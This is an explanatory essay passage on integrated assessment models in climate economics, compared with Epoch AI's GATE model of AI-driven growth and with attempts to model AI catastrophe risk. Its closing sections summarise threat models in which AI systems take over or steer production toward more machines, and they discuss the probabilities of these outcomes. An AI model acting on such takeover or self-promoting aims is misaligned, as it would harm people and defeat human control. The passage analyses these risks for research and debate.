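Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, and a coalition that included 24 states followed on 19 March. Both cases are before the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026) reported in mid-August that the main arguments still had no schedule. Both sources support the repeal and accuse the court of stalling until a new president can reverse it, but some of the delay came from the challengers' request that EPA reconsider. If the challengers win, the finding would be restored but the SCC would not, because the president withdrew the SCC separately.

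### Where the figure survives

The president's order binds only federal agencies. New York adopted its own value of carbon in 2020, about $125 a ton at a discount rate of 2 percent, and Colorado requires its utility regulator to consider the SCC. Abroad, Canada's environment ministry adopted values based on EPA's new estimates in 2023, and Germany's environment agency recommends about €300 a ton for emissions in 2024. Hahn and Ritz also say that the Netherlands, Finland and Italy have used a global SCC.

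Washington State has tied itself most closely to the old federal figures. A 2019 law requires its electric utilities to include the cost of greenhouse gas emissions when they plan new power supplies, using the values listed under a 2.5 percent discount rate in a table from the interagency group's 2016 document. The White House has withdrawn that document, but the state's utilities must still use the table.

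## How did the larger scenario models shape climate targets, and how accurate were they?

Governments that agree on a temperature limit, as they did in the Paris Agreement of 2015, need to know whether the world can stay within it and what that would take. They don't need a social cost of carbon for that. Most of the answers have come from process-based IAMs, the large models of energy and land use that usually leave out the damage from warming.

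### The cheapest way to stay within a limit

A modeller starts by turning the temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit. *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) gives a budget of 600 to 1,200 billion tons from 2016 onwards for at least a two-thirds chance of staying below 2 °C. People were emitting about 40 billion tons a year, which would use up the budget in 15 to 30 years.

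The model contains a forecast of how much energy and food people will want. It also contains a list of ways to supply them, each with a cost, an amount of emissions and often a limit on how fast it can grow. In many of these models, software then looks for the combination that meets demand at the lowest total cost over the century:

minimise Σ cost(t) / (1 + r)^t, while keeping Σ E(t) ≤ B

Here cost(t) is the cost of the whole system in year t, r is the discount rate, E(t) is net emissions and B is the budget. Other models, including GCAM and IMAGE, solve for one period at a time instead of the whole century at once.

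Only total emissions count towards the budget, so a ton avoided in 2030 counts the same as a ton avoided in 2080. If the last ton avoided had a lower present cost in one year than in another, the software would move cuts to the cheaper year. On the cheapest path, the carbon price therefore has the same present value in every year and so rises at the discount rate r. At 5 percent, it doubles about every 14 years, so the most expensive cuts come late.

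Because the models leave climate damage out of the total cost, exceeding the carbon budget in 2060 does not raise that cost, provided that emissions are back within the budget by 2100.

### How the models entered IPCC reports

The IPCC uses these models in two ways. Climate scientists put the emissions from selected scenarios into physical climate models to project temperature and rainfall. The IPCC's reports on cutting emissions compare the scenarios themselves to show which energy systems would meet which limits. Anderson and Peters count 900 such scenarios, from about 30 models, in one round of IPCC reports.

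In *Anticipating futures through models*, Van Beek, Hajer and colleagues (2020) used documents and interviews to trace how the models became prominent between 1970 and 2015. They identify five phases, which differ in how the models linked science and policy. They attribute the models' success to their breadth and to modellers who worked to stay relevant to policy. Co-author Detlef van Vuuren is a leading developer of scenarios, so this is partly an insider's account.

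Staying relevant narrows the questions modellers work on, because once politicians have chosen a limit, they ask how to meet it, not whether they should have chosen it. As emissions kept rising and the limits became stricter, modellers needed some way to make the total emissions in their scenarios fit within them.

### Borrowing from the end of the century

The scenarios relied on negative emissions, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Net emissions, E(t) in the budget equation, can then fall below zero, so removals late in the century cancel earlier emissions. Anderson and Peters examined 76 scenarios that were likely to keep warming below 2 °C. In many of them, the amount removed was about as large as the entire remaining carbon budget.

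Most of these removals came from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow, a power station burns them, and equipment captures the carbon dioxide and stores it underground. The power station also sells the energy it produces, which makes BECCS look cheaper than other kinds of removal.

Discounting makes future carbon removal look even cheaper. Suppose that avoiding a ton of emissions today costs $50 and removing a ton in 60 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the future $200 is worth only $11 today, so the model's lowest-cost plan is to emit the ton now and remove it later. At 2 percent, the $200 is worth $61, so the plan is to cut emissions now. Many of the models also treat future technologies as known in advance, so their calculations leave out the risk that removal will fail or cost more than expected.

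*The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect for a budget of 1,000 billion tons. The last row assumes that the carbon price rises at the discount rate.

| | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions above the budget before removals bring them back | 46% | 16% |
| Carbon price today | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 80 years | about $1,040 | about $270 |

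The difference between 46 and 16 percent of the budget is about 300 billion tons that later generations would have to remove. Emmerling's team recommended that modellers lower their discount rates, partly for fairness between generations. The 2 percent rate matches the median in Drupp's survey of experts.

Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020) found in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* that net removal in two IAMs depended largely on how the modeller had written the climate target into the model. A limit on cumulative emissions in 2100 allows emissions to exceed the budget first, with the excess removed later. Under a limit on peak warming, there is little reason to push emissions below zero afterwards. Glen Peters, one of the critics of 2016, was a co-author.

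### "An unjust and high-stakes gamble"

Anderson and Peters objected to the physical scale of the carbon removal in these scenarios. The scenarios typically needed one to two times the area of India for energy crops, and some would have required moving biomass equal to half of the world's primary energy use. Many had the technology in large-scale use as soon as 2030, though only one large demonstration plant existed in 2016. Modellers usually published net emissions, which unintentionally hid how much removal the totals included, and policy makers hardly discussed the removal.

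In their main argument, Anderson and Peters compare two mistakes. If governments cut emissions quickly and carbon removal later turns out to work, they have spent more than they needed to. If they rely on removal and it fails, the world is left with high temperatures, and poor communities that emitted little suffer most. Anderson and Peters therefore wanted research on removal to continue while governments planned as though it would not work at scale. Their reasoning is close to the min-max regret method.

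Lackner (2016), in *The promise of negative emissions*, replied that Anderson and Peters had given no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed other cuts. Lackner develops machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so he had an interest in the question, but the objection is fair, because countries had failed to cut emissions for decades before most politicians had heard of BECCS. Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign site, recounts that the letter compared removal to a life preserver, which rescuers should throw even if it may not save the swimmer. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was like letting someone jump into a torrent because a rescue device might be invented in time. Lackner's analogy is about developing removal, which both sides supported, while the critics' is about how much to emit in the meantime.

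Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, suggested that scenarios have a "world-making" power, because they can help to bring about the future they describe. A scenario that meets 2 °C at a tolerable cost makes the limit look achievable, so governments can more easily adopt it and put off expensive cuts. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what governments would have agreed in Paris if the scenarios had shown how little time was left without carbon dioxide removal.

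Modellers have since made some of these assumptions more explicit. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven new scenarios for the next IPCC reports and say that the low ones account for limits on how fast carbon removal can grow. Two of the seven return to 1.5 °C by 2100, one with as little overshoot as its designers thought plausible and the other with more. Readers can compare the two to see what a delay would require.

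Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the scenario with more overshoot removes 2,360 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2150, equal to about 60 years of today's emissions. About 1,750 billion tons of that would be stored underground, which exceeds the prudent limit of 1,460 billion tons proposed in one recent study. Among the scenarios with deep emissions cuts, the one with the least removal still requires 655 billion tons. Many removal technologies are at an early stage, so the large-scale use by 2030 included in older scenarios now looks very unlikely.

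### The price of solar power

Modellers underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020, which nine IAM teams had produced for a comparison project. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year.

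The price of a solar power system that cost $1,000 in 2010 would have fallen over ten years to $768 at the average projected rate and to $539 at 6 percent a year. At the actual rate, it fell to $197. The errors in the 2,905 projections were not independent, because each team ran its own model many times with the same basic assumptions about solar power, but no team's range included the actual rate.

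The causes lie in how the models represent learning. Many use Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. How much costs fall each year then depends on that percentage and on how fast production grows. The examples in the table are invented, except for the 44 percent figure, which is the average yearly growth in solar energy over 30 years.

| Yearly growth in cumulative production | Cost reduction per doubling | Yearly fall in cost |
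|---|---|---|
| 44% | 20% | 11% |
| 15% | 20% | 4% |
| 15% | 10% | 2% |

A limit on growth therefore slows the fall in cost, and a low learning rate slows it further. Many modellers also set a floor below which the technology's cost could never fall. They used these restrictions because building solar panels early makes later ones cheap, and software that takes the whole century into account would otherwise build them faster than anyone could install them. But nobody knew the right limits, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for floor costs. Actual costs had already fallen below several of the floors.

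Way and colleagues instead forecast costs from past trends and give a range of error. Researchers had tested the method on 50 technologies, making about 6,000 forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened next. Way and colleagues use it to estimate that a rapid switch to clean energy would save many trillions of dollars, even before counting climate damage. Comparing their results with those of IAMs is a little unfair, because their tests on solar, wind and batteries used the actual growth in production, whereas the IAM teams had to project growth as well as cost. But this only partly excuses the IAM teams, because a forecast that another researcher published in 2010, using the simple form of Wright's law, was far more accurate than any IAM projection of the time.

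The mistakes about solar power and BECCS both favour delaying emissions cuts. Assuming that solar power is expensive makes cutting emissions now look costly, and assuming that carbon capture and storage will be cheap makes waiting look sensible. Way and colleagues point out that the cost of capturing and storing carbon has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. Such errors can also spread to DICE, which takes its backstop price from process-based models.

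Some researchers now test such projections against the past. North American Clean Energy's *Computational “Time Machine” Shows Solar and Wind On Track for 2°C Target* reports on a 2026 study in *Nature Energy* that projects the growth of wind and solar power from the experience of individual countries. The researchers say that their model, given only data up to 2015, correctly predicted what has happened since. They ran this test when the outcome was already known, so comparing the model's projections with the next ten years of growth will be a better test.

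### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Models in which clean energy stays expensive also tend to project more coal use. In 2011 modellers published four scenarios for climate scientists to use, and the highest, RCP8.5, had coal use rising fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions tripling by 2100. The 8.5 is the scenario's radiative forcing in that year, in watts per square metre. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that RCP8.5 came from near the 90th percentile of published scenarios with no climate policy. Such growth in coal use seemed more plausible in 2011 than it does now, because coal use had grown by nearly 50 percent in a decade.

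RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios that described a world without climate policy, so it was easy to mistake for a forecast of what such a world would be like. Many papers called it "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Other no-policy scenarios, outside the four, were just as plausible and had much lower emissions.

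In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario. Hausfather and Peters then argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Christopher Schwalm and his co-authors replied that year that RCP8.5 still closely matched total emissions to date, and total emissions matter most for warming.

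That was a weak test of a scenario for 2100, because the four scenarios had not had long to diverge. Yearly emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then levelled off and have since been closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle scenarios. In SSP5-8.5, which replaced RCP8.5 in 2017, emissions average almost 100 billion tons a year from 2024 to 2100, compared with about 40 billion today.

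A better defence of RCP8.5 is that scientists need to study high warming even if high emissions are unlikely. Warming may release more carbon from soils and permafrost than expected, so even moderate emissions could cause high warming. Hausfather puts the chance of reaching 4 °C under current policies at about 3 percent by 2100 and about 25 percent by 2150. But researchers who use RCP8.5 for this purpose have to describe it as a test of extreme warming, not a forecast.

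The 2026 scenarios leave out the old worst case, SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues call emissions that high "implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. The table gives Hausfather's estimates for SSP5-8.5 and three of the new scenarios.

| | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tons) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 7,600 | 4.7 °C |
| High: governments reverse climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3 °C |
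| Medium: policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,810 | 2.9 °C |
| Very low: as close to 1.5 °C as plausible | 310 | 1.6 °C |

The lowest scenario has also become warmer, because the rapid emissions cuts that older scenarios assumed from 2020 never happened. Its temperature now peaks at about 1.8 °C before carbon removal brings it down.

Only part of the drop in the highest warming projections is progress. Hausfather and colleagues compare today's policies with the average of the older no-policy scenarios, which reached about 3.5 °C, and conclude that policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7 °C. The remaining 1 °C of the gap between RCP8.5 and the medium scenario exists because RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome. Even the 0.7 °C is uncertain, because the average treats every published scenario as equally likely. The scenarios also came from the kind of model that had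 projected that solar power would stay expensive, so part of the apparent progress may be the correction of a bad forecast.

The misreading had political consequences. A White House order of May 2025 cited RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science, and a year later President Trump claimed that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had neither made the scenario nor withdrawn it. RealClimate (2026), a site run by climate scientists, calls the replacement routine and says researchers had planned it for years. The timing was routine, but the word "implausible" is stronger than a routine update requires. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the complaint about "business as usual" was "a reasonable criticism".

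Some critics think the new high scenario is still too high. AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, objected to a draft, partly by comparing it with an older scenario in which the population approaches 13 billion and coal use rises fivefold. Emissions in the final version are about three-quarters of those in the older scenario, which answers some of the objection. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that plausibility is "a subjective judgment". They also asked the modelling teams to leave out the effects of warming on the economy, an omission that matters most in the hottest scenarios.

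The designers give no probabilities for any of the seven scenarios, because the methods for estimating them require choices on which researchers disagree. Readers who want a forecast will therefore have to pick a scenario themselves, as they did with RCP8.5. The designers say that nobody should consider the medium scenario the most likely, though it is the obvious choice.

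## What happens when the same design is used to forecast AI and growth?

In March 2025 the research institute Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and called it an integrated assessment model. Its design is very similar to that of DICE. GATE links a description of how companies build AI to a model of economic growth, much as DICE links a description of the climate to a growth model. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out the equations in *GATE*. They don't discuss DICE or any other climate model, and the only work by Nordhaus they cite is about growth.

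| | DICE | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Stock that builds up | Carbon in the air | Effective compute |
| What adds to it | Emissions from production | Investment paid for out of production |
| Link back to the economy | Damage function | Automation function |
| Effect on output | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Who decides | A planner maximising discounted welfare | The same |

The difference in the fourth row has a large effect on errors. In DICE, damage lowers output and therefore emissions, which slightly dampens any error in the damage function. In GATE, automation raises output, which pays for more computing, which allows more automation. An error in the automation function therefore grows each time this loop repeats.

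### From investment to computing power

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Its unit is the FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. If better software halves the number of steps needed for a result, effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

The planner can spend money on chips, on research into better chips and on research into better software. Over a year, the stock of effective compute C changes by

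ΔC = g × C − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

S is software efficiency and g is its growth rate. H is the computing power a dollar buys, about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year at the start of 2025, and I is the value of new chips at normal prices. Each year, 30% of the stock wears out. Better software improves every chip in use, including those bought before hardware advances that benefit only new chips.

Chip factories take years to build, so GATE makes rapid expansion very expensive. With the default settings, if the world's stock of chips doubles in one year, the added chips cost ten times their normal price.

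Research spending R raises the efficiency of software at the rate

g = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

and a similar equation governs hardware. In both, growth slows as efficiency nears a physical or theoretical limit. With λ at 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only 10 percent. φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find. In its documentation for the model, Epoch AI explains that progress can keep accelerating when λ/φ is above 1, and slows down when it is below 1 even if investment rises. The documentation lists a ratio of 1.25 for software, but the values in the paper give 0.44. The gap comes from a factor of 0.35 for converting research money into research effort, which the paper applies to λ but not to φ. Epoch counts the returns to research among the model's most important parameters, so a difference across the threshold of 1 is not a small matter.

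### From computing power to output

The planner divides effective compute between training, which produces more capable systems, and running those systems. Letting a system run for longer can replace some training. By default, 100 times as much computing at run time is worth 10 times as much training, up to a maximum boost of about 300. Call the largest training run, with this boost included, X. The share of the world's tasks that AI can do is then

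f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log X − log X₀) / (log X₁ − log X₀)

when X is between X₀ and X₁. Below X₀ the share stays at 10 percent, and above X₁ it is 100 percent. This is the automation function. Epoch sets X₁ at 10^36.5 FLOP, against 5 × 10²⁵ for the largest training run at the start of 2025. A second parameter, the "FLOP gap fraction", says how much of the distance between those two numbers, counted in powers of ten, lies above X₀. Its default of 55 percent puts X₀ at about 10^30.6, and from there each tenfold increase in X automates another 15 percent of all tasks.

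Computing power that the planner does not use for training creates "digital workers" for the tasks that AI can do. The easiest task needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year per worker, a figure based on an early program for reading characters. The hardest needs 10²⁴, based loosely on an estimate for the human brain. At 2025 prices, the chips for each worker on the hardest task cost a million dollars.

Output is

Y = A × Z^0.65 × K^0.35

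K is ordinary capital, and A is productivity, which GATE holds constant. Z combines the work done on all tasks:

Z = (average of zᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

zᵢ is the number of workers, human and digital, on task i. With ρ at −0.65, plenty of work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose digital workers are so plentiful that the automated tasks no longer limit output, and that capital stays fixed. Output is then proportional to (1 − f)^(−1.65) if people can move freely to the remaining tasks, and to 1/(1 − f) if they can't move at all. GATE offers both assumptions and uses free movement by default. The table shows output relative to its level when AI can do 10 percent of tasks.

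| Share of tasks automated | People move freely | People can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 38 | 9 |

Most of the gain comes from the last tasks. In the full model, some of the extra output is then invested in more chips and capital.

The planner in GATE chooses all spending to maximise discounted welfare, with η at 1.45 and a discount rate of 5 percent. Erdil and colleagues justify the 5 percent by citing the rates that governments use to discount future consumption, which correspond to R in the Ramsey rule. But their equation applies it to welfare, so it works as pure time preference (δ). With growth of 2 percent a year, the planner discounts future consumption at 5 + 1.45 × 2 = 7.9 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for Nordhaus in his dispute with Stern. The high rate discourages investment, so correcting it would probably make the model's growth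 even faster.

### An automation function with little behind it

Pindyck's complaint about the damage function applies to the automation function almost word for word. No theory implies that the share of automated tasks should rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power, and Erdil and colleagues say they chose the form because it is easy to work with.

The evidence for its three parameters is also thin. X₁ comes from a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing needed for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Epoch allows values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, which differ by a factor of a hundred million. Epoch derived the starting share of 10 percent partly by running the historical share of spending on computing backwards through GATE's own production function, so it depends on the rest of the model being right. Epoch admits it has "only weak evidence"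 for the FLOP gap fraction. The default value amounts to a guess that automation will become noticeable after about ten more years of growth in computing at the recent pace.

The next table tests this function the way Weitzman tested the damage function. It gives the share of tasks automated for three values of the FLOP gap fraction, all within Epoch's range. With the full boost from running longer, the largest system at the start of 2025 is close to the first row.

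| X, in FLOP | 40% | 55% (default) | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 10³⁰ | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 10³² | 10% | 32% | 53% |
| 10³⁴ | 48% | 62% | 74% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers could hardly tell the three apart using data from the first row, just as they can't tell Nordhaus's damage function from Weitzman's using records of mild warming. The choice of X₁ matters even more. At 10³² FLOP, AI can do 78 percent of tasks if X₁ is 10³³ and 10 percent if X₁ is 10⁴¹. By the simple calculation above, output would be about ten times higher in the first case than in the second.

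The parameter ρ has a similar problem. It represents how easily one task can replace another, but Epoch took its value from a survey of how easily capital can replace labour in the US economy. When the share of automated tasks rises from 10 to 50 percent, output grows by a factor of 1.6 with ρ at −5, 2.6 with the default and 9.9 with ρ at −0.2. Epoch treats all three values of ρ as possible.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI reports that building GATE made its researchers consider large accelerations in growth more plausible, because bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't do seemed overrated. The strength of those bottlenecks in GATE depends heavily on ρ, so this conclusion is only as strong as the evidence for ρ's value. Epoch AI advises optimism about growth in the same post, but only moderate confidence.

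### World growth of 23 percent in 2027

The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025), who reviewed GATE in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, report that its default scenario has world output growing by 23 percent in 2027. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.2 percent for that year. Before they examined the model, both put the chance of growth like GATE's at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that a world average that high would have to include miners who dig by hand and people who clean houses.

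They also tried other settings in the public version. Lowering the FLOP gap fraction from 55 to 40 percent delayed the surge in growth by only a year, to 2028. With the most pessimistic values the website accepted, the world economy still grew by 10 percent in 2030. Benzell objected that a model of this kind should at least allow for a future without such a surge. If users can change every number, but only within ranges that all lead to rapid growth, they may think the conclusion is robust.

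Epoch describes these results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It says the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns, and that the model probably does badly close to full automation and afterwards. It also warns that the software may fail to find the best plan, and recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. But when Epoch announced GATE on X, it wrote that the model predicts 30 percent annual growth, and a figure like that reaches more people than the documentation does.

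The planner explains part of the gap between GATE's results and the official forecast. By default, the planner knows for certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and starts investing accordingly in 2025. Real investors don't know this, can't capture all the benefits of their research and don't act together. Epoch acknowledges that the model's investment can therefore be far from the real figures from the start. Optional settings make the planner unsure how far automation can go, or reduce the returns to research. The default scenario is closer to a plan for what would be best if we knew full automation was coming than to a forecast of what people will do. The same is true of DICE's optimal path, though Barrage and Nordhaus also run DICE with the weak policies that governments actually have.

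### What the reviewers wanted changed

Benzell and Fradkin thought Epoch had put its effort in the wrong place. Its model covers chips and software in detail, and Benzell praised the distinction between training and running a system, which he had not seen handled so carefully in economics. But the step from computing to automation, on which everything else depends, is an assumed curve. DICE has the same imbalance, with a detailed carbon cycle and an assumed damage function.

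They also objected to how GATE combines tasks. A single parameter, ρ, sets how well any task can replace any other, including hedge-trimming for bus-driving, and Benzell had no idea how anyone would estimate it. He added that several companies train similar systems at the same time, while GATE's planner never pays for the same training twice.

The economist Ben Golub was more favourable. In a review on Epoch AI's website, he recommended publishing the paper with changes and expected its account of technical progress to become a benchmark. He objected that ρ stays constant, although people and AI systems may work together quite differently in ten years. For example, a program that once helped an expert might begin to supervise one. He also questioned whether companies do too little AI research. Companies ignore the benefits to others, but they also ignore harms such as a loss of control over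 weapons, so slower development might be better for society.

Golub defended the made-up equations. Modelling has to begin somewhere, he wrote, and functional forms provide "a starting point to argue about". This is the best case for GATE, and the model's history so far supports it, since anyone can find the weak points above by reading the published equations, as was also true of DICE. Neither Golub nor Benzell was a complete outsider, however. Epoch thanks Golub for his feedback on the model, and Benzell says he commented on it while Epoch was still building it.

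GATE's omissions could bias its growth forecasts in either direction, and nobody knows which errors are larger. The model leaves out any effect of AI on science and invention outside computing, which Erdil and colleagues think could make its forecasts too low. It also leaves out the need for training data and the extra difficulty of physical work, which probably makes them too high.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

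In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus had already considered whether improvements in computing could make growth accelerate without limit, and looked for signs of such an acceleration in economic data. In his model, the answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. If it replaces labour easily enough, capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent and growth keeps accelerating. If not, the slowest-growing parts of the economy limit overall growth.

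If an economy is heading for a singularity, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster beforehand, capital should take a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Nordhaus ran seven tests for such signs, and five failed. In the other two, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be roughly a century away or more.

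The AI boom mainly affects a test that the economy had already passed, which is whether information technology's share of capital is rising. Epoch estimates that the major AI companies spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024, or 0.2 percent of world output, and such spending raises that share. The results of the tests the economy failed are harder to reverse because they depend on faster growth in the whole economy, and an official forecast of 3.2 percent growth for 2027 implies no such change.

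But GATE also shows that Nordhaus's tests could be falsely reassuring. The tests extrapolate from the past, and in GATE's automation function the share of tasks that AI can do stays flat until computing power crosses X₀. Until then, productivity and wages could look quite ordinary. The tests are good evidence that no acceleration has begun, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do half of all work.

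### A curve that decides the date

A dispute over a smaller model shows how completely the choice of functional form can determine a result. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied a model of when AI would match the best human programmers. One version extrapolated the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

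Lifland and Jurkovic gave roughly 40 to 45 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 10 × d, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal objected that AI's current ability hardly matters on this curve. The table shows why, using an example in which the first doubling takes five months. It gives the time until AI can do tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours).

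| Time horizon today | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 65 months | 37 months |
| 0.9 milliseconds | 164 months | 48 months |

Making today's systems a million times less capable adds more than eight years to the first forecast and less than one to the second. titotal also argued that the accelerating curve fitted the historical data poorly. Lifland and Jurkovic replied that progress must accelerate eventually, because a system that can do every task a person can, however long the task takes, has no finite time horizon. They also accepted some of the criticism and changed the model.

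Their reply is a reason to expect the curve to bend at some point. It doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10 percent is the right figure, and the forecast date depends on both. In December 2025 a replacement model from the same group put the full automation of programming about three years later than the original had. The group attributed the later date mainly to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before then.

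### Forecasts that someone can mark

In early 2026, the *AI 2027* team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened, less than a year after publishing them. By the team's own rough estimate, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37. Climate economists can rarely check their projections so soon. Nordhaus had to wait 25 years before he could compare his first DICE projections with much history, and most of what DICE projects is still to come.

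Checking forecasts soon after they are made helps most with quantities that people already measure, such as test scores, company revenue and the size of training runs. It helps less with the steps that matter most in GATE. World growth figures for 2027 will be available in 2028, and if they are near 3 percent, GATE's default scenario will have failed. But that result won't show whether the automation function was wrong or real investors spent less than the model's planner. To find out, researchers would have to record how much work AI takes over as training runs grow. They can start with the systems now in use, whereas climate economists can't observe an economy at 5 °C of warming.

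## Does the economics of AI catastrophe need a model like the climate one?

GATE forecasts how fast AI will change the economy, but it doesn't estimate the likelihood of catastrophe. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that nobody had a model of the catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that natural selection would probably favour AI systems over people. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that biology and economics have many models of selection, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without using one.

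Cowen widened the complaint in May on EconTalk, an economics podcast. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also thought people worried about AI were too ready to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk. The discussion thread *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes his main point. He said that anyone can look at the models for Covid and climate change and decide whether to believe them, and "then they're tested against data". But after some 20 years of serious discussion of AI extinction, he said, "there isn't a single model done".

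Cowen is right that people can inspect climate models, which is how Pindyck and Weitzman found so much to criticise. His claim about testing holds for the physics of warming, but much less for the economics. Climate economics doesn't have a tested model of how the world ends either, because its damage functions are guesses at high temperatures.

### Attempts to meet the challenge

One reply in the thread was that an unprecedented event provides no data to fit a model to. Ten million years ago, nobody could have used a trend to show that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. A forecaster would have needed a story about the invention of weapons, which is probably not what Cowen means by a model.

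Another contributor thought that researchers could test part of the argument. Many fears about AI depend on a system that improves itself, but some self-improving systems are harmless. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until the ore runs out. A compiler, which translates programs into a form computers can run, can make itself slightly more efficient, but the gains soon shrink. These systems differ in how much improvement each extra unit of effort produces, which researchers can measure for AI. The contributor also suggested checking whether a model implies that a self-improving AI should have destroyed humanity in 1982, and revising it if it does.

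Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came closer to what Cowen had asked for. In their model, competing firms use AI in production, including the production of more AI. Some machines steer production towards making more machines instead of what people want. Unless people can see perfectly how the machines work, these self-promoting machines upset any efficient arrangement, and the only stable outcome leaves people with catastrophically little to consume. Cowen wrote of an earlier version that "we finally have a model of some of these claims", in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post also titled *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. The model shows how competition could fail to protect people, but gives no probability that it will.

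The interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives a probability of AI catastrophe. It starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who split the danger into six steps: AI systems that can plan and understand their situation become possible; people have strong incentives to build them; safe versions prove much harder to build than dangerous ones; the dangerous ones cause great damage; people fail to stop them taking over; and the takeover ruins humanity's future. Users enter a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and the model multiplies the six. Carlsmith's own figures give about 5 percent.

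Experts who reviewed the report disagreed widely. Their median estimate was 9.15 percent, but a distribution fitted to their answers puts half of experts below 1 percent and a tenth above 15 percent. The gap between 9.15 and 1 percent may come partly from treating each expert's answers on the six steps as independent, when someone who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about others.

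Uncertainty about the inputs can also mislead a reader. If each of the six steps has a probability of 60 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent. If each step is instead equally likely, independently of the others, to have a probability of 30 or 90 percent, the average product is still 4.7 percent, but the median falls to 2 percent. Someone who looks only at the median might wrongly conclude that the added uncertainty has reduced the risk.

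The effect reverses if survival requires the six successes. With the same numbers, the average chance of catastrophe is 95.3 percent and the median rises to 98 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the list of steps. Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe look unlikely, whereas a list of everything that must go right makes it look likely, and multiplying the probabilities can't establish which list describes the world.

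A commenter defending the model conceded that experts would have to judge the later steps. To estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan, for example, governments consult experts and run war games. The commenter added that Covid models, one of Cowen's own examples, combined equations for the spread of the virus with often mistaken guesses about behaviour.

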